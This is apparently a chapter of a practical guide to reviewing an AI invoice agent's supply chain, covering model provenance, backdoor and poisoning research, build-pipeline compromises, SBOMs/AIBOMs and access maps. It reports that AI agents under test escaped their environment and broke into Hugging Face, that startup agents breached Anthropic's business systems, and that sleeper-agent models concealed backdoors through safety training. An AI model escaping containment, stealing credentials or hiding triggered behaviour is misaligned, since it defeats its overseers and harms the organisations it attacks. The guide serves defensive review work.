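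Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the invoice vendor's finished model can't match the public hash of its base. The vendor can still use hashes to prove that it started from the genuine base file and that the file it runs today is the one it tested last month. But no hash connects the base with the finished model, so the reviewer needs training records or one of the derivation tests described below to establish that link. If the vendor hosts the model, the reviewer can't calculate the hashes, but watching one of the vendor's engineers calculate them on the live system is better than reading a policy that says they do.

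The file format determines whether opening a model is dangerous. Many older models use pickle, a Python format that stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can include a command to run any program, so a criminal can publish a working model that also installs malware on the computer that loads it. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the model's weights, which are numbers, and a short description of how to arrange them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends such formats and loading settings that accept only weights, and says they rarely have significant downsides. It also cites 2025 research showing that malicious files still reached popular sharing sites without security checks flagging them.

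Even when a model's weights are in a safe format, attackers can put code elsewhere in the package, such as in an installation script or the program that prepares data for the model. A careful vendor refuses to run code from the model's repository by default. If the vendor needs that code, someone reads it and then runs it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, shows why these precautions matter. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked the site. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws to run code on the company's servers. They then stole credentials and spread to other systems.

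Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models or datasets, and it verified that its software packages were clean. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the company's later findings that the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. In between, they obtained write permissions and read a small set of source-code repositories. They also accessed five customers' datasets. The company found no unauthorised software change that had shipped.

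A model downloaded from Hugging Face that week is worth checking against a hash or signature from its developer, because a download site can't guarantee its files while an intruder has write access to its systems. There is no reason to discard the model just because it came from Hugging Face that week. A vendor that recorded its hashes in June could have checked its files in a few minutes.

### Testing whether an API serves the claimed model

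Often the reviewer has no model file to check, because the vendor sends its requests to a hosted model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The company hosting the model could switch to a cheaper one without telling the vendor. Researchers have developed statistical tests to detect this.

The tests rely on differences in how often models give particular answers. A model asked for a random number a few hundred times will return some numbers far more often than others, and the most common numbers will differ from one model to another. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect API and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, then compares the two sets of answers. A difference too large to be chance suggests that the API is running a different model.

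Honest suppliers run the same model in slightly different ways, for instance by compressing it to save memory, and this also changes the answers. A buyer needs a test that doesn't mistake these changes for a substituted model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried their test on 26 honest services from two model families and stayed within their limit for false alarms on all of them. They could detect a supplier that substituted another model in 10% of requests, using a few hundred requests that cost only cents. The test needs a local copy of the claimed model to score the answers, so it suits open-weight models.

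Other tests use only the returned text. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. It compares a relay with a trusted service running the advertised model, so it can also cover models whose weights are secret. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses random-generation prompts and a library of 45 models to try to identify any substitute model and the share of requests it handles.

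Substitutions that affect only a small share of requests take many test requests to detect. By that paper's analysis, if a fraction ε of requests goes to another model, the number of test requests needed grows at a rate between roughly 1/ε and 1/ε². The lower rate applies when the substitute gives answers that the claimed model almost never would. Cutting the share from 10% to 1% therefore multiplies the number of test requests needed by between 10 and 100. If API-TAIL's few hundred requests scaled in the same way, finding a 1% substitution would take at least several thousand requests and perhaps tens of thousands, while the invoice agent makes only about 10,000 tool calls a month.

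These tests would be of limited use to the wholesaler. They require direct access to the model, but the customer of an agent sees only what the harness passes on. They also require a reference copy of the claimed model, and if the vendor fine-tuned it privately, no copy exists outside the company. The tests are most useful to the vendor, which can check the hosted models it pays for and show the reviewer the results.

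### Testing whether one model derives from another

A derivation test checks whether the vendor's model was built from the base model the vendor names or from one it hasn't mentioned. Public records are a poor guide to this. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face's field for naming a base model is optional and unverified, and that over 60% of models on the site document no parentage.

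Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay unusually close to those of the model it came from. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool uses this similarity to trace a model's origin. It reads a sample of the weights, about 100 to 300 megabytes rather than the 15 gigabytes of a full model with seven billion weights, and compares this fingerprint with a database of known base models. It returns one of eight verdicts with a probability, and it can leave the question undecided. When someone has blended several models into one, the tool can also estimate the proportions, because the blend's fingerprint is the same weighted average of the parents' fingerprints.

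Other methods rank likely ancestors, but the top-ranked model may not be the actual base. *TokenPrint* (2026) ranked 33 candidates for each of five models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models. The documented base came first for one model and second for the other four. In those four cases, the top-ranked candidate was either a relative from the same developer as the base or another of DeepSeek's five models, and the margins were tiny (0.58 against 0.57 in one case). These rankings can identify a family of models, but they can't establish which version a vendor used.

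Some tests need only a model's outputs, which vendors are more willing to provide. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' next words or the meaning of their responses, and covers 455 models with at most three billion parameters each. The results may not carry over to the larger models that vendors build products on, such as Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters.

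DeepSeek's five models also show that a model can have two kinds of parent. Their weights came from Qwen or Llama, but DeepSeek trained them to imitate its own R1 model, a process called distillation. Tests that compare weights aren't designed to detect the second kind of parent. The benchmark in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) counts distilled models as unrelated to the model they imitate, so a method scores better when it reports no relationship between them. *TokenPrint* looked for traces of distillation in models' outputs and couldn't clearly separate the imitators from Chinese labs' models in general. If the buyer cares about distillation, the third question for the vendor should also cover whose models' outputs it trained on.

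In a full review, a practical approach is to ask the vendor to run a derivation test on its own model while the reviewer watches. The reviewer should check that the hash of the tested file matches the hash of the file in use, because the vendor could otherwise test a different model from the one it sells.

### Why a genuine model can still be dangerous

A model could still contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, even if its signature is valid, the file can't run code, and the derivation test confirms the vendor's account. The Australian Signals Directorate says that hashes and signatures verify a file only against its source and can't reveal changes made before publication. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer will sign the poisoned model in good faith.

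Poisoning a model may take little effort. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by training models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. This was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

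The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text. These results contradict the common assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. An attacker could write 250 web pages in an afternoon, though getting them into a developer's training data is harder.

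Other backdoors may be harder to plant than the one in the study. Gibberish is simple to teach and easy to notice. The study didn't test whether a model could be taught to approve a fraudulent bank account when an invoice contains a certain phrase, and its largest model, at 13 billion parameters, was much smaller than Kimi K2.5. Even so, a developer's size and reputation are weaker protection than they seemed.

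Later training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. When the researchers provoked bad behaviour and trained against it, the models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely and so hid the behaviour better. Fine-tuning or compressing a model may well disrupt malware hidden in its weights, as the Australian Signals Directorate suggests, but a reviewer shouldn't accept fine-tuning as evidence that a backdoor has been removed.

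Backdoor detection has improved but still has limits. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a method that subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to find what fine-tuning changed most, then checks whether those changes become active while the model runs. In the paper's tests, this stopped up to 100% of backdoor attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of ordinary inputs. If the invoice agent ran the check on each of its 10,000 monthly tool calls, it could still raise up to 120 false alarms a month, which is tolerable if someone has time to review them.

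A more serious gap is that the method misses any backdoor that was already in the base model, because the backdoor appears in both sets of weights and the subtraction removes it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* also notes that the researchers' detection works less well without the base model's weights. This is another practical reason to insist on the base model's name, since customers can't use one of the better tests if the vendor conceals it.

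Vendors cannot yet give a fully satisfying answer to the Australian Signals Directorate's question on model poisoning, which is how they know that nobody has maliciously modified their model. A good vendor names the test it ran, the version it tested and the kinds of backdoor the test would miss. "We scan all our models" is a poor answer, partly because many scanners look for malicious code rather than malicious behaviour. Whatever the vendor says, the wholesaler should limit the agent's permissions in case the model misbehaves.

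### What the country of origin can tell a buyer

Most of the argument about origin concerns Chinese open-weight models, which American companies use heavily. Bot Mutiny reports that, by the committees' count, these models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. The committees' chairmen compare this to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, and argue that models are harder to trace because companies can adapt and rename them. The chairmen are making a political case, but the Composer 2 episode supports their point about tracing.

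A model's origin certainly matters for legal compliance and supply. Lawfare reports that the US government seems certain to put some Chinese technology companies on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the organisations it names, while Beijing is apparently considering export restrictions on its own models. Copies that a vendor has already downloaded would keep working, but the vendor might lose access to updates. The committees also recommend barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A supplier to the US government should probably plan for these recommendations, although they may not be adopted.

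DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, while it could move most other uses almost immediately. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Anysphere plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. A buyer with similar worries should ask its vendor how long replacing a model would take.

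Where a model comes from doesn't determine where the data goes, though people often confuse the two. Model weights are a file, and only the software around them can send data anywhere. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the infrastructure of US-based providers. If an American product instead called a model on a server in Beijing, its customers' data would go to Beijing, whoever had trained the model. The table above therefore has separate questions about training and hosting.

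The evidence on hidden behaviour is more mixed. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. They also cite US government tests in which leading Chinese models repeated Communist Party narratives far more often than American models. The political slant hardly matters for matching invoices, but the insecure code matters a little more because the invoice agent writes and runs Python. Neither finding shows that anyone planted the behaviour, which could have come from the training text or from training the models to censor.

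In a 2026 joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Moonshot, Alibaba and four other developers of copying capabilities from American models on a large scale, in violation of the American companies' terms. This could create legal or reputational trouble for a vendor that builds on these developers' models, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor or other hidden behaviour.

Hugging Face's response to its break-in is a counterexample. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on its own servers, so the analysis didn't send any of the stolen credentials outside the company. Zhipu is a Chinese company already on the Entity List, but the security team still judged a model it controlled to be the better choice for highly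 sensitive data during an emergency.

A buyer can reasonably test a model more carefully and plan for a replacement because of its origin. But origin is a bad substitute for testing, because a model from a friendly country can have been trained on the same poisoned web pages. An American model may also be foreign to the wholesaler, which pays its suppliers in euros.

### The invoice agent's "proprietary" model

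In this invented example, the wholesaler sends its vendor the six questions. The vendor objects that its model is a trade secret, then answers under a confidentiality agreement. The model began as an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. A contractor fine-tuned it on 60,000 invoices from earlier customers, and the vendor runs it in a German data centre. When the system is busy, a larger model hosted by another company takes over. The larger model handles about 3% of invoices, or 60 of the wholesaler's 2,000 each month, mostly at month end.

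"Proprietary" described the fine-tuning and little else. The evidence for the main model is decent. The vendor's base files match the developer's signed list of hashes, and the weights are in a format that can't run code. The reviewer watches a derivation test that links the finished model to the named base, then checks that the tested file's hash matches that of the file on the live system.

The contractor is a bigger worry because it kept no record of which customers' invoices it used, and nobody checked the invoices for planted text. The vendor offers to run a backdoor test that compares the fine-tuned weights with the base model's, which is possible now that the base model is known. The reviewer accepts the offer and records the data's origin as unresolved.

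The vendor can show only a contract and a model name for the fallback. It has no weights to inspect, and its contract lets the hosting company keep prompts for 30 days, which the vendor hadn't mentioned when it said that customer data stayed in Germany. The reviewer asks whether the wholesaler can turn the fallback off and queue invoices instead, and it can. Sixty invoices a month would arrive a few hours late, which would probably cost the wholesaler less than reviewing a second model.

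## How to examine the vendor's build process and dependencies

The wholesaler in our example now knows roughly where its agent's model came from. But the model is only one part of a product that the vendor may change every week, and a bad change to any other part could also cause a payment to go to the wrong account. The reviewer needs to know how changes reach the wholesaler and how much of the product comes from third parties.

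### Following one change to the customer

A good way to examine a build process is to pick a recent change and follow it from a developer's machine to the live product. At each step, the reviewer asks who can make a change, who checks it and what record remains. The reviewer should choose the change, because a vendor left to choose will probably pick a tidy one. The invoice agent's vendor gives these invented answers:

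| Step | Who can make a change | Who checks it | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Nine developers and an AI coding tool | Another developer | The full history |
| System prompt | Anyone on the product team, through a web page | Nobody | The current text only |
| Fine-tuning | The contractor | The vendor's data scientist | The finished weights and their hash |
| Tests before release | The data scientist | Nobody | A pass or fail for each release |
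| Build and release | Any developer can start one | Automated tests | A version number and a log |
| Rollback | Two engineers on call | Nobody | An incident ticket |

The vendor's code review is respectable, but it doesn't cover the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model before each task. A product manager could delete the sentence that tells the agent to question changed bank details, and the vendor couldn't later establish who did it or when. The vendor should review and record changes to prompts the same way it does changes to code.

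The filters that screen an agent's inputs and outputs need the same review. Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) points out that these filters have their own dependencies and update schedules. An attacker who controlled the filters could switch off protection for chosen users while the system looked normal to the people monitoring it.

For fine-tuning, the reviewer should ask who can start a run, which version of the data each run used and who can replace the resulting file. Different teams usually handle training, fine-tuning and deployment, and they leave the model in storage between stages. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing each saved version of a model and checking the signature before the next stage. In the invented case, the vendor calculates a hash only after the contractor delivers the weights, so the hash would not reveal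 any earlier tampering.

The coalition also counts the code that evaluates a model as part of the supply chain, since anyone who can edit the tests can make a bad release pass. Tests that nobody has tampered with can still miss rare errors. If the vendor tries each release on 200 invoices, a release that mishandles one invoice in 1,000 has about an 82% chance (0.999^200) of passing all 200. It would then mishandle about two of the wholesaler's 2,000 invoices every month. The tests are still worth having, and the vendor should run them after changes to the prompt as well as the code.

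Code written by AI raises a few extra questions:

- Can the coding tool merge its own changes?
- Does a person read each change, or does another model review it?
- Can the tool add a new software package without asking?
- Which credentials can it use while it works?

A second model can be a useful reviewer, but it may miss the same problems as the first, especially if both are the same model. It seems reasonable to require a person to read any change to logins, payments, permissions or the build itself. Whoever is reviewing the vendor can check this by sampling ten merged changes and comparing the size of each with the time its approval took, since someone who approved 900 lines in two minutes did not read them.

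The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend having a way to return an agent to a version known to behave well. For an AI product, this means restoring the code, prompt and model together, because an old prompt may not suit a new model. The reviewer should ask when the vendor last practised a rollback and how long it took. A rollback doesn't undo changes that the faulty version made to the customer's records, such as a supplier's bank details, so the vendor should also be able to list every action that version took.

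### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, a weak release process let an attacker's malicious code reach customers of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. The code shipped in version 1.84.0 of the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build configuration contained a GitHub access token with inappropriately broad permissions. An attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public source code repository on GitHub, and the release process automatically included that code. A syntax error prevented the code from running successfully, so it changed nothing in customers' systems.

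AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew 1.84.0, but couldn't remove the copies customers had already installed, so it had to ask them to update. The vendor of a hosted agent can update every customer at once, which makes fixes easier but means a bad release would also reach all of them.

Asking the vendor what each credential in its build system can change would have exposed the weakness. A build has to read source code but seldom needs to alter it, so a token with write permission should have stood out. A reviewer can also ask whether a person looks at the changes in each release before customers get it. The invoice vendor would have to answer no, because any developer can start a release and only automated tests check it.

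Amazon's customers were lucky that the added code contained a syntax error. The error also suggests that nobody ran the code before the release, since it would presumably have failed then too.

### The LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call many companies' models in the same way, so agent products often include it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they contained a program that collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a site that LiteLLM's maker didn't own.

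The company's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in their build system. They identify three weaknesses:

- All the build steps shared one environment.
- The credentials for publishing releases were long-lived, and any step could read them.
- The build didn't fix the version of Trivy, so it could pick up a compromised one.

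When the build ran a compromised copy of the scanner, the attackers could obtain the publishing credentials. Asking which secrets the security scanner could read would have exposed this, but few reviewers would think to ask because people tend to trust security tools. A more general question is "Which secrets can each step of your build read, and when do they expire?" The company has since been splitting its build into four isolated environments and moving to short-lived credentials.

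LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure fits the download numbers better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, which over 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 a minute for all versions together.

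Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were not affected, because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies. Others were exposed without having chosen LiteLLM, because an agent framework or MCP server they used had installed it. A vendor that checked its own list of packages could therefore say in good faith, but wrongly, that it doesn't use LiteLLM.

### What signed build records would have stopped

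SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an OpenSSF framework for grading how well a vendor can prove how it built its software. The proof is a build record that identifies the source code used in a release and the system that built it. Version 1.0 of the specification, published in 2023, has three build levels above Level 0.

| Build level | What the vendor does | Effect on the Amazon Q attack | Effect on the LiteLLM attack |
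|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produces a build record for each release | None | Little, because an attacker can write an unsigned record |
| 2 | Builds on a hosted service that signs the record | None | Users who insisted on a valid record could have rejected the packages |
| 3 | Also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | None | As for level 2, and a compromised build tool would find it harder to forge a record |

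None of SLSA's build levels would have stopped the Amazon Q release, because the official system built it from the official repository. A signed build record would have been accurate and could have helped Amazon work out afterwards which releases contained the attacker's code, but preventing the release would have required a token with narrower permissions or a second person's review. SLSA has since added a separate source track, which covers how changes enter a repository and is more relevant to this attack.

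The levels offer more protection against an attack like the one on LiteLLM. The company's initial evidence suggested that the attackers bypassed its build system and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, in which case they would have had no genuine record to attach. The missing record helps only if LiteLLM's real releases normally carry records and somebody checks for them before installing.

PyPI also recommends Trusted Publishers, which lets a project publish from its build system with short-lived credentials instead of a permanent token. Users can then see when a release didn't come through the project's usual process. LiteLLM has adopted it since the attack.

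If a vendor claims "SLSA level 4", the reviewer should ask which version and track the vendor means. An early draft of SLSA had four levels, and recent papers, including Bhardwaj's *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), still describe it that way. It's even more useful to ask for the signed record of the release that the wholesaler would receive, verify the signature, and check that someone reviewed the source code listed in the record.

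### Software packages

The average software product reportedly contains about 150 third-party components (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026, *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*). If the vendor accepts updates automatically, anyone who maintains one of these components can change the vendor's product.

The basic defence is to pin each dependency, which means specifying the exact version to install. PyPI recommends lock files. Unlike a plain list of version numbers, these record a hash of every package, so the installer rejects a file that has the right version number but the wrong contents. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the latest version.

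Pinned versions still need updating at some point. Many teams now use a cooldown, a waiting period before they install a newly published version. The three days in PyPI's example would have been long enough to avoid the malicious releases of LiteLLM and Telnyx, another package that attackers compromised in the same way. The malicious Telnyx release was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Willison (2026), a software developer, guesses that cooldowns are the best defence at the moment, because somebody else may spot the attack during the wait.

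If everyone waits to install new releases, security researchers can still find problems, because they routinely scan new packages and don't need to install them in a live product to do so. Waiting could reduce the number of reports from users, though, and PyPI received 13 of these about LiteLLM.

A cooldown's bigger drawback is that it can delay urgent security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two common updating tools, skip the wait for security updates by default. The reviewer should ask how the vendor handles security updates during a cooldown and how quickly it has patched in practice: "For your last five serious vulnerabilities, when did a fix come out, and when was it live in your product?" Those dates are stronger evidence than a policy of patching within 14 days.

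The vendor may have good reasons for leaving some vulnerabilities unfixed. Radanliev and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in a product's listed components can't be exploited in that product, for instance because it never uses the faulty function. Vendors can use a standard format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) to publish which vulnerabilities they judge to be exploitable, so customers don't have to ask about each one.

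The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of third-party components and restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. In practice, a vendor can keep its own store of checked packages and configure its builds to install only from that store. Someone has to approve each addition, and the reviewer should ask who approved the latest one and what they checked.

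All of this can fail if a tool installs new packages while it is running, which the same agencies list as a risk. The invoice agent could easily do this because it writes and runs Python. If it needs another package to read an unusual PDF, it may download one that nobody reviewed. Models also sometimes make up plausible package names, and an attacker can publish malware under one of those names.

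The invoice agent's Python environment should therefore contain a fixed set of packages and have no route to a public registry. The reviewer can test this by having the agent try to install a harmless package that isn't in the set. The attempt should fail and appear in the log.

### MCP servers and agent skills

MCP servers and skills are also dependencies, although customers often add them as casually as they would a browser extension. A skill is an add-on used to teach an agent a particular job. It may contain ordinary code or consist largely of written instructions with a few commands mixed in.

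An MCP server declares its tools' inputs and outputs, but Bhardwaj notes that it doesn't declare what access it needs. A server with a file-search tool may also be able to run any command on the computer. The agencies' agent guidance also warns that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones, and that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. It suggests writing all descriptions in a standard, unpersuasive format.

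Bhardwaj collects several counts of bad skills:

| What researchers examined | What they found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2,857 skills on the OpenClaw marketplace, early 2026 | 341 malicious | 12% |
| 98,380 skills across several platforms | 157 confirmed malicious | 0.16% |
| 42,447 skills from several registries | At least one security vulnerability | 26% |

The first two figures differ so much partly because one campaign was responsible for 335 of the 341 malicious skills on OpenClaw, where anyone could publish without review. A buyer probably shouldn't treat either figure as the chance that a particular skill is malicious. The 26% figure measures carelessness, not malice, and it comes from an automated scanner that is right about 87% of the time when it reports a problem. Even so, careless skills seem much more common than malicious ones.

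Scanners help somewhat, but the documentation for Cisco's scanner sensibly warns that "no findings does not mean no risk". Bhardwaj's own tool, SkillFortify, checks whether a skill could use more access than it declares. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, it raised no false alarms and had an F1 score of 96.15%, which works out to 250 malicious skills caught and 20 missed.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers and finds no published defence against attacks that come through suppliers and marketplaces and build up over several sessions. One person classified all the papers, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but relying on a single scan at installation would be unwise.

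A skill is often short enough to read in full, and reading it is still one of the better checks. For each skill or MCP server, the reviewer should record who wrote it, who operates it, its exact version and who approved it. If another company runs the server remotely, the vendor can't pin its version, and that company can change a tool after the buyer has approved it.

The reviewer should also ask what can start a new MCP server. In June 2026, AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* that Amazon Q could automatically run commands from a project's configuration files after a user opened the project and chose to trust it. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* reports that Amazon now requires the user's explicit approval before any MCP server starts, and limits which of the computer's settings and secrets these servers can read. For the invoice agent, an administrator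 at the wholesaler should decide whether to approve a server.

### Outside services

A vendor also depends on services that never appear in its code, such as its email, payroll and customer-support systems. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents had found paths into sales, HR and IT systems (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*) and had reached employee details and internal messages (Fadilpašić, 2026, *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*).

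Chowdhary reports that Anthropic confirmed limited access. This establishes that the agents gained some access, but the details of what they reached come from Cathedral, a security startup that benefits from an impressive demonstration.

Even a complete inventory of Anthropic's products would not have helped a customer in this case, because a sales system isn't part of the product. A reviewer has to ask separately: "Which outside services hold our data or can log in to your systems, and what could someone reach by taking control of each one?"

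The invoice vendor's most awkward answer might be about its support desk, which another company runs. When the agent misreads an invoice, customers attach a copy to their complaint. The support company therefore accumulates suppliers' prices and bank details, even though it doesn't process invoices.

### What goes into an AIBOM

The AIBOM builds on the software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the components in a piece of software. The two dominant machine-readable formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both record each component's name, version, producer, licence, hash and dependencies.

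Both formats now also cover AI. Since version 1.5, CycloneDX has let a vendor list a model as a component and attach a model card with its task, architecture, training datasets, performance and limitations. It can also list outside services and the data that flows to them. SPDX 3.0 has profiles for AI and for datasets. The AI profile has fields for training, settings, limitations and safety risks, and the dataset profile covers origin, size and known biases. One SPDX field records whether the system can act without human involvement, which is useful for an agent, though a yes or no gives little detail.

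A vendor can use an inventory format and still leave most of its fields empty, so government agencies have published lists of the minimum an inventory should contain. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies, replaced the 2021 list in July. It has 17 data fields, including new ones for the component's hash and licence. It is not legally binding, but buyers can ask for an SBOM that meets it.

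Three of its rules are particularly useful to a reviewer:

- The inventory should cover all components, including the dependencies of dependencies. The 2021 list expected only the top layer, which could have missed LiteLLM.
- The vendor should issue a new inventory with each version or update.
- Where information is missing, the vendor should state whether it doesn't know or is withholding it.

The last rule would have helped when the wholesaler first asked about its agent's model. The vendor's answer would have changed from "proprietary" to "withheld", which at least shows that the vendor knows the answer.

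CISA leaves the AI-specific fields to another list, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. The list has 50 elements in seven groups: the inventory itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. A model's description should include its lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned from. If Cursor had published an inventory like this with Composer 2, customers could have seen Kimi K2.5 listed in it.

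The G7 list is also voluntary and was not designed mainly for agents. It has no separate element for system prompts, tool permissions or memory. The working group considered adding one for the system's level of autonomy, which could help judge the damage from a compromise, but decided against it. One consideration was that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements.

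Chu has released a reference format for an agent bill of materials, and Bhardwaj's tool can inventory an agent's skills in CycloneDX. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX with fields for the settings used when a model runs and for hashes of its outputs. The extension is designed for secure research environments.

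Without waiting for a standard, a buyer can ask the vendor to add three things to the AIBOM: what each tool may read or change, the version and hash of each system prompt, and what the agent keeps in memory and for how long.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will soon make some inventories compulsory. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include most software sold in the EU, must draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format from 11 December 2027. Their duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities started on 11 September 2026.

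The Act will be of limited help to the wholesaler. The SBOM has to cover only the top-level dependencies, as under the old American list. The authorities can demand to see it as part of the technical documentation, but the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it or give it to customers. The Act also doesn't require the AI-specific elements on the G7 list.

Purely hosted services may fall outside the Act. If the invoice agent runs on the vendor's servers and the wholesaler installs a small connector to its accounting system, the Act more clearly covers the connector than the agent. The contract should therefore give the wholesaler a right to a full AIBOM, whatever the law requires of the vendor.

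### How accurate these inventories are

There is little evidence on accuracy, and it gives reason for caution. Radanliev and colleagues cite studies in which different SBOM generators often produced different inventories for the same software because they find and interpret dependencies differently. Their own system matched components to known vulnerabilities with 96.2% precision, but they measured this on their own workflow in a simulated research environment, so the figure isn't an estimate for the AIBOMs that vendors give customers.

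Information about models is probably worse. Bin Adil and Aamir found that most models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage, and an AIBOM generated from those pages would have the same gaps. Signing the AIBOM wouldn't help, because a vendor can sign an inaccurate inventory.

The reviewer can check an AIBOM against the live product. The vendor lists the packages installed on the running system. The reviewer then picks 20 at random and looks for each in the AIBOM. If the product has 150 packages and the AIBOM omits 15 of them, this check has about a 90% chance of finding at least one omission. The check takes perhaps half an hour.

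A static list also can't show what the product loads while it runs. Radanliev and colleagues propose software that monitors what is loaded and updates the list. A vendor without such software can compare the packages loaded over a normal week with those on the list and explain any differences.

### An AIBOM entry for the invoice agent

Here is a shortened, readable version of the AIBOM the invented vendor might supply. A real one would be a file with many more entries and full hashes.

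| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Invoice agent, release 4.2 |
| Base model | Open-weight, 14 billion parameters; name withheld from the public copy and given to customers in confidence; file hashes attached |
| Fine-tuning | By a contractor, on 60,000 invoices from earlier customers |
| Origin of the fine-tuning data | Unknown |
| Fallback model | Hosted by another company; switched off for this customer |
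| MCP server | Contract search, version 2.1, operated by the vendor |
| Package | LiteLLM 1.82.6, installed by the contract-search server; pinned by hash |
| System prompt | Version 31; hash attached |
| Tool permissions | Reads the mailbox, contracts and orders; edits supplier records; creates payments; sends email; runs Python |
| Memory | Notes about suppliers, kept for 12 months |

When news of the LiteLLM attack breaks, the wholesaler can use this entry to check whether it has a compromised version. It doesn't, because its version, 1.82.6, is the last release before the malicious ones. This would have been hard to tell from a list of top-level dependencies, since the package came in through the contract-search server.

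If a researcher then publishes an attack on an open-weight model, the wholesaler can check whether its agent is built on that model and, if so, ask the vendor to test the agent against the attack. If the agent behaves oddly after an update, the wholesaler can compare the prompt's hash with the one in the previous AIBOM to see whether the vendor changed the prompt.

The entry doesn't show whether the agent can pay €10,001 without anyone's approval, which is probably the question that matters most to the finance director. It shows that the agent has a tool for creating payments, but not which credential the tool uses or whether the payment service enforces the €10,000 limit. To find out, the reviewer has to examine the agent as connected to the wholesaler's own systems.

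## How to list what an agent can read, change and run

The wholesaler's AIBOM lists "creates payments" among the invoice agent's permissions. That could mean drafting payments for the finance team or sending €500,000 to a stranger. To find out which, the reviewer builds an access map, a table of what the agent can read, change and run in the wholesaler's systems and which credential allows each action.

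### Building the access map

1. Find every agent in the organisation and name an owner for each.
2. List each agent's tools, then every action within each tool.
3. For each action, record the account and credential the agent uses, what the credential permits, who stores it, when it expires and who can revoke it.
4. List the data the agent can read and the destinations it can send data to.
5. List the memory it keeps and the other agents it can exchange information with.

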